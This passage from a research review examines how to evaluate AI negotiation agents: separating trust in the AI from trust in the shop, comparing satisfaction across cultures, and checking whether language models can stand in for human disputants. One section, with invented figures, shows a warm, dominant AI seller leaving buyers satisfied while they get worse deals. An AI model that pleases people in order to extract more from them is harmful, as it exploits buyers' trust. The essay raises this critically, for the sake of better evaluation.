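The inventory's relationship questions refer to "your counterpart", which is ambiguous when an AI negotiates for a shop. A buyer might like the AI but distrust the shop, or trust the shop but resent arguing with its software. The AI may also not remember the buyer, and the shop could soon replace it.

People seem to care whom an AI represents. In the Osaka bargaining game, Fu and colleagues found that people and the AI reached agreement earlier when another participant might receive the AI's earnings. But this result doesn't show whether goodwill toward an AI would carry over to a company.

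The simplest improvement is to ask buyers about the AI and the shop separately. A more convincing test would offer some buyers a second negotiation with the same AI representing a different shop, and offer others a second negotiation with a different AI representing the same shop. If buyers who had a good first experience were more willing than other buyers to negotiate again, but only when the shop was the same, their relationship would be mainly with the shop.

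Researchers should also report how often participants choose "not applicable", an option on every question in the inventory. Some people may choose it because they find the idea of a relationship with software absurd. If 40% choose it after negotiating with an AI and 5% after negotiating with a person, the two averages come from different kinds of participants.

### Comparing ratings across cultures

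An average satisfaction of 5 may not mean the same thing in two countries, because people may differ in how readily they use the ends of a scale or criticize someone they have just met. The question about losing face is especially risky, because cultures differ in what face means and how much it matters. The students who first tested the inventory also all attended one American university, so their results can't establish that it works elsewhere.

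Before comparing averages across countries, researchers need to check that the questions work the same way in each one, as with the questionnaire on dignity, face and honor. They can also compare the gap between ratings of human and AI partners within each country. Suppose people in one country rate human sellers at 5.8 and AI sellers at 5.3, while people in another rate them at 4.8 and 4.3. The second country looks less satisfied with AI, but the gap is half a point in both.

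This comparison removes a general tendency to give high or low ratings. It doesn't correct for people in one country avoiding extreme answers, which would also shrink the gap. Checking the result against a choice, such as whether people return to the same seller, can therefore help. Choices are also hard to compare across countries, since a given bonus is worth more in some than in others, but they don't depend on how people use a rating scale.

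### Reporting satisfaction beside gains

An agent can please people while taking more from them, perhaps partly because people who trust a bad offer may be satisfied with it. Fu and colleagues cite experiments by Shen and Jin in which consumers changed their counteroffers less when bargaining with an algorithm, because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was stronger among people from poorer backgrounds.

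A report on an AI seller should therefore show satisfaction alongside what both sides gained. The following results are invented, and the averages include disputes that ended without agreement.

| Seller | Agreements | Buyer's points | Seller's points | Buyer's satisfaction | Buyers who return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 80% | 52 | 50 | 4.4 | 45% |
| AI without a set personality | 84% | 56 | 47 | 4.8 | 50% |
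| Warm and dominant AI | 85% | 43 | 61 | 5.1 | 52% |

Buyers who face the warm and dominant AI are the most satisfied and return at the highest rate, but they get 9 fewer points than buyers who face a person. A company that published only the last two columns could claim that customers prefer its AI without revealing that they get worse deals from it.

Researchers could also test whether buyers stay satisfied after learning what deal they could have had. After the first rating, they would show buyers both sides' points and the best deal the seller would have accepted, then ask the same questions again. If satisfaction fell from 5.1 to 3.9 with the warm and dominant AI but only from 4.4 to 4.2 with a person, much of the AI's advantage would have depended on buyers not knowing what they had given up. If satisfaction with the AI stayed high, buyers may have valued the respectful treatment enough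 to accept a worse deal. This test should come after any offer of a second negotiation, because the information could change whether people return.

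## Replacing human participants with simulated ones

Testing whether an AI works better in one country than in another might require about 2,000 disputes. If half paired two people and half paired a person with the AI, the study would need 3,000 people. Just paying them would cost $15,000 at the KODIS rate of roughly $5 each. Finding them could be harder than paying them, since KODIS recruited fewer than 350 Mexicans in eight months. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether a language model could also play the customer.

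### What a stand-in has to match

Simulated disputants would need to reach agreements similar to those people reach, and fail to agree about as often. They would also need to use similar tactics, and to get angry and calm down at similar points. If they didn't get angry, testing an agent against them could not show whether it is good at calming people.

Simulated participants should vary as much as people do. If every simulated customer is close to the average, the agent never negotiates with one who is furious enough to walk away.

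Above all, an agent's results with simulated people must predict its results with real people. A model that perfectly imitates arguments between two people could still predict those results poorly, because people treat an AI differently than they treat each other.

### Simulated buyers and sellers in the jersey dispute

In September 2025, *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* compared 248 human disputes from KODIS with 250 disputes simulated by each of four models. In each simulated dispute, the same model played both buyer and seller.

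The researchers gave each simulated disputant a personality based on the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). They drew a level for each trait from the range found among the KODIS participants, then turned it into three adjectives, adding "very" for a strong trait and "a bit" for a weak one. The instructions for a strongly disagreeable seller might include "very unkind".

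| | Average rounds | Ended in a walk-away | Average gap between the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.5 | 13% | 33.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.3 | 0% | 34.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.6 | 22% | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8.3 | 18% | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.6 | 53% | 13.5 |

Claude's simulated disputants came very close to the human score gap but almost never walked away, while Gemini's walked away four times as often as people did. An agent might therefore seem able to settle any dispute when tested with Claude but hopeless when tested with Gemini.

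The researchers suggest that Gemini's small score gap may reflect overly balanced deals, but the walk-aways could also explain it. If a failed dispute counted as a gap of zero, the gap in Gemini's completed agreements would have averaged about 29 points.

To compare tactics, the researchers measured how much each dispute relied on proposals, concessions, facts, threats, appeals to rules and so on. They then calculated the distance between pairs of disputes, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Two human disputes were 0.127 apart on average. A human dispute and a Claude dispute were only 0.018 further apart, but with the other three models the distance nearly doubled.

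This method can fail to detect that simulated disputes vary too little. Suppose threats make up 20% of the messages in half of human disputes and 40% in the other half. Two human disputes picked at random then differ by 10 percentage points on average. If threats make up exactly 30% of every simulated dispute, each one also differs from every human dispute by 10 points. The model would get a perfect result without producing a single dispute like a real one. Researchers should report the spread of behavior separately, as this study did for anger. The models' anger followed a more uniform course than people's, although GPT-4.1 and Claude varied more than the other two.

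GPT-4.1 came closest to matching how people's anger changed over a dispute, but all four models seemed angrier than people. On a scale from 0 to 1, anger averaged 0.29 among people, 0.47 for GPT-4.1 and 0.65 for Claude. These figures may be inflated, because they come from an older emotion classifier that gave some messages strange scores. In one published dispute, it scored a message 0.83 for anger even though the simulated buyer acknowledged that both sides felt hurt and offered to take down a review in return for an apology.

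No model matched people on everything. Claude had the most realistic tactics and GPT-4.1 the most realistic anger, so the choice between them would have depended on which a researcher needed. Newer models may do better, but their training data may include KODIS, so a fair test would need new human disputes.

### Personality and role

Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, used the same 248 human disputes to test whether personality affects models as it affects people. They simulated 500 disputes with GPT-4o mini and 250 each with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They regressed every result on both parties' traits and on whether the negotiator was the buyer or the seller.

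In all three models, more agreeable negotiators scored lower, by 4.4 points per step of agreeableness with GPT-4o mini, 4.5 with Gemini and 2.5 with Claude. Among people, no trait significantly predicted the score. Each step up in agreeableness was associated with an estimated gain of 0.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2.6 to 4.0. If the human and simulated personality scales are comparable, this interval excludes effects as large as those in GPT-4o mini and Gemini, but narrowly includes one as large as Claude's.

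The models seem to have treated "agreeable" as an instruction to give in. A company that tested its agent on simulated customers with different personalities might conclude that agreeable customers are easy to exploit, even though the human data show no sign of this.

For other traits, the human results are too uncertain to be a good target. People high in neuroticism, for example, accepted offers less often, and none of the models showed this in the main analysis. But only seven of the 90 personality effects that Kwon and colleagues tested in people were significant, and chance alone would produce four or five.

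Being the buyer or the seller made a much bigger difference than personality. Human buyers scored about 6 points more than human sellers. Gemini's buyers scored 11 points more than its sellers and Claude's 24 more, while GPT-4o mini's buyers scored 34 points less. A seller's agent that did well against GPT-4o mini might therefore have done so because it faced unusually weak buyers.

Some of these gaps probably come from the simulation's setup. Human buyers care most about the refund, but the simulation randomly assigned how much each disputant valued the refund and reviews. The instructions also required the models to negotiate at least three issues and to offer a trade-off whenever they rejected an offer. Kwon and colleagues found that people usually began by arguing over the facts, while the models relied more on proposals and conceded earlier. They describe the models' style as transactional,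 but it was partly a result of the instructions.

### Tactics in Diplomacy

The jersey dispute is a single scenario. In December 2025, Li and colleagues made a similar comparison using 4,000 online Diplomacy games between people. They looked for eight tactics, including discussing moves, building rapport, apologizing and reassuring the other player.

People who used these tactics more tended to gain more territory. After the researchers adjusted for how much each player wrote, discussing moves and building rapport were still associated with gains, while reassurance was associated with slightly worse results. Matching people's tactics is therefore a different goal from playing well.

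The researchers then took 1,000 moments from these games and had three open models write the next message in a player's place. Magistral, a model with 24 billion parameters, came closest to the human mix of tactics. A small Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 was furthest from it. All three did poorly at sharing personal thoughts and offering reassurance.

Further training on 18,420 human messages made the models' tactics more like people's, especially in their use of rapport, compliments and apologies. But the researchers had selected messages from periods when the player gained territory, so the models learned to imitate people who were doing well. A stand-in for ordinary people would also have to imitate their mistakes. The comparison also used each model's average mix of tactics, which shows little about how varied those tactics were, and the models never played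 a full game.

### Changing the language

Two studies in 2026 show that having a model negotiate in another culture's language changes the results, but neither shows that this makes them more like the results of real people from that culture.

*The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, January 2026) paired four models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, against one another in 4,320 games in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati. In the Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati games, each model received an instruction in English to speak and bargain only in the chosen language. The English games had no language instruction.

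In the ultimatum game, where refusing the proposed split leaves both players with nothing, the models accepted 93% of offers in English, 87% in Punjabi and 84% in Gujarati. They accepted 88% in Hindi, which was not significantly different from English. Opening offers averaged 43 out of 100 in English and 38 in Punjabi. These patterns largely held when the researchers reworded the instructions.

The other two games gave different results. When the models haggled over a price, language had no significant effect on who gained more. When they exchanged resources, they traded about 17% more in the Indian languages but got about the same payoffs.

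The choice of model could matter far more than the language. In the English price game, GPT-4o took almost the entire gain of 20 as the seller, while GPT-3.5 took less than 1. Switching languages changed the average seller's gain by only about 1.

Sinha and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence about how real people negotiate or about cultural norms. The differences reflect patterns in the models' training text, and any resemblance to a stereotype may also come from that text.

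Eom and Khandwekar (November 2026) varied both language and personality in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*. Copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash haggled over 12 classified ads in English or Korean, for 432 negotiations. Some buyers had instructions to be cooperative, others to be headstrong, and the rest had no personality instructions. Half the sellers urgently needed cash. The researchers then repeated the whole experiment with Qwen3.7 Flash.

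| Buyer's personality | Gemini, English | Gemini, Korean | Qwen, English | Qwen, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% | 48.6% | 63.9% |
| None specified | 25.0% | 73.6% | 22.2% | 36.1% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% | 33.3% | 45.8% |
| All buyers | 52.5% | 77.3% | 34.7% | 48.6% |

Both models reached more agreements in Korean, although Qwen's overall difference was borderline significant. The buyers' opening offers were almost the same in both languages. The gap appeared later, when the Korean-speaking sellers conceded more.

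These results don't show that Koreans are more accommodating, because the agreement rate also depended on the model and the instructions. Among cooperative buyers in English, replacing Gemini with Qwen lowered the agreement rate by 50 points, twice the overall effect of switching Gemini to Korean. English-speaking buyers with no specified personality also settled less often than headstrong ones. Many of them treated their target price as a strict limit, while the headstrong buyers' instructions allowed them to concede to save a deal. This difference in instructions widened the gap between English and Korean.

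Eom and Khandwekar translated the personality instructions along with the conversation, so "headstrong" may be a stronger or weaker instruction in Korean than in English. They also warn against using their results to stereotype human negotiators. The results do give a company that deploys an AI seller in both languages a reason to check whether customers get different deals depending on which one they use.

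### Predicting how an agent will do with real people

None of these studies tested whether an agent's results with simulated people predict its results with real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) did, but for customer service rather than negotiation. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria asked a GPT-4o agent to change orders or return goods, and the researchers compared its success with them to its success when a model played the customer.

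The choice of simulator affected how capable the agent appeared. Across all 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 76% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

For the comparison with people, the researchers chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs. They measured the prediction error as

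*E* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>* |*h<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>i</sub>*|

where *h<sub>i</sub>* is the success rate with people at difficulty level *i*, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the rate with simulated customers and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the share of human attempts at that level.

Averaged over the six levels, the agent succeeded 50% of the time with simulated customers and 45% with Americans. These averages are close because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancelled out, but the error was 15 points. The agent succeeded with 31% of Americans on the tasks where every simulated run had failed, and with only 39% on the tasks where 60% of simulated runs had succeeded.

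Part of this error comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. A task that failed five times partly through bad luck would probably succeed more often in new runs, even with the same simulated customer. A second set of simulated runs would have shown how much of the error the sorting explains.

Among people aged 18 to 34, the simulation error was 13 points for white Americans who spoke Standard American English, 16 for Kenyans, 18 for Nigerians, and 19 for both Indians and Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. With only about 40 people in each group, the exact ranking is uncertain. But if simulations are less accurate for some groups, they could hide the differences that a cross-cultural study is meant to measure.

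The simulated customers were also too polite, using expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39% of their messages, compared with 20% for people. The researchers blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failed tasks they examined with human customers, but for only 40% of those with simulated customers. A developer who relied on simulations would therefore spend too much time on the agent's errors and too little on helping it cope with confused customers. An angry dispute would probably be even harder to simulate, because the customer also has reasons to bluff, exaggerate or leave.

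### Reasonable uses of simulated people

Simulated disputants are well suited to finding faults in an experiment before anyone takes part. A trial run might show that the menu can't record an agreement the disputants have reached, or that a seller can raise their bonus by putting all 100 points on an apology. Such faults are real even if the model behaves nothing like a person. But a clean trial run doesn't prove that the instructions are clear, because people may misunderstand instructions that a model follows correctly.

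It is also reasonable to screen agents with simulated participants. *SoCRATES* (2026) tests AI mediators on simulated disputants, each with a personality, a cultural background and 100 points divided among the issues. A company could use a similar setup to reject agents that reveal their walk-away value or promise refunds that its policy forbids. It should use several models as customers and ignore small differences in score. If changing the simulator can move a result by 9 points, a 4-point lead is weak evidence that one agent is better. The company should then test the remaining agents with real people.

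Simulations are much less reliable for confirming a hypothesis about human behavior. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses a comparison by Cui and colleagues of simulations with 156 published experiments. Depending on the model, simulations reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If a single model had both rates, a significant result from it would be almost no evidence that the effect existed in people.

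Researchers can correct this kind of error if they also have human data. Suppose 10% of 5,000 simulated disputes fail. In 200 disputes between people, 18% fail, but simulations of the same disputes predict only 9%. The simulated rate is 9 points too low in the disputes researchers can check, so the corrected estimate is 10% + (18% − 9%) = 19%.

Hullman and colleagues recommend methods of this kind, and Vaccaro and Curhan point to them as a way to combine human and simulated negotiations. The benefit depends on how well the simulation predicts individual disputes. If predicted and actual results correlate at .5, the 200 human disputes can give at most the precision of about 267 human disputes without simulation. At a correlation of .2, they give the precision of about 208, a gain that would hardly justify the effort.

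The least defensible use of simulated participants is to predict how people in a particular country will react without collecting data from them. A simulation can be accurate on average across countries and still be wrong about the differences between them. If two countries have the same agreement rate, and the simulation overstates it by 3 points in one and understates it by 3 in the other, the average error is zero but the simulation shows a 6-point difference.

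Adding cultural details to the instructions doesn't solve this. *Cross-Cultural Simulation of Citizen Emotional Responses to Bureaucratic Red Tape* (2026) gives its simulated citizens values drawn at random around their country's average on a well-known set of cultural scores. The researchers had to assume how much people within a country differ, so the simulation can't measure it. The instructions also partly supply the differences between countries. The study sensibly compares the simulated emotions with those of real people, since without that check a researcher might only learn what the model associates with a country. Hullman and colleagues cite research in which models playing members of a demographic group sounded more like outsiders' ideas of the group than like its members.

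Researchers could still use a simulated Mexican buyer to form a hypothesis, such as that an early apology works better in Mexico than in Canada, but they can only find out whether it is true by testing human buyers from both countries.
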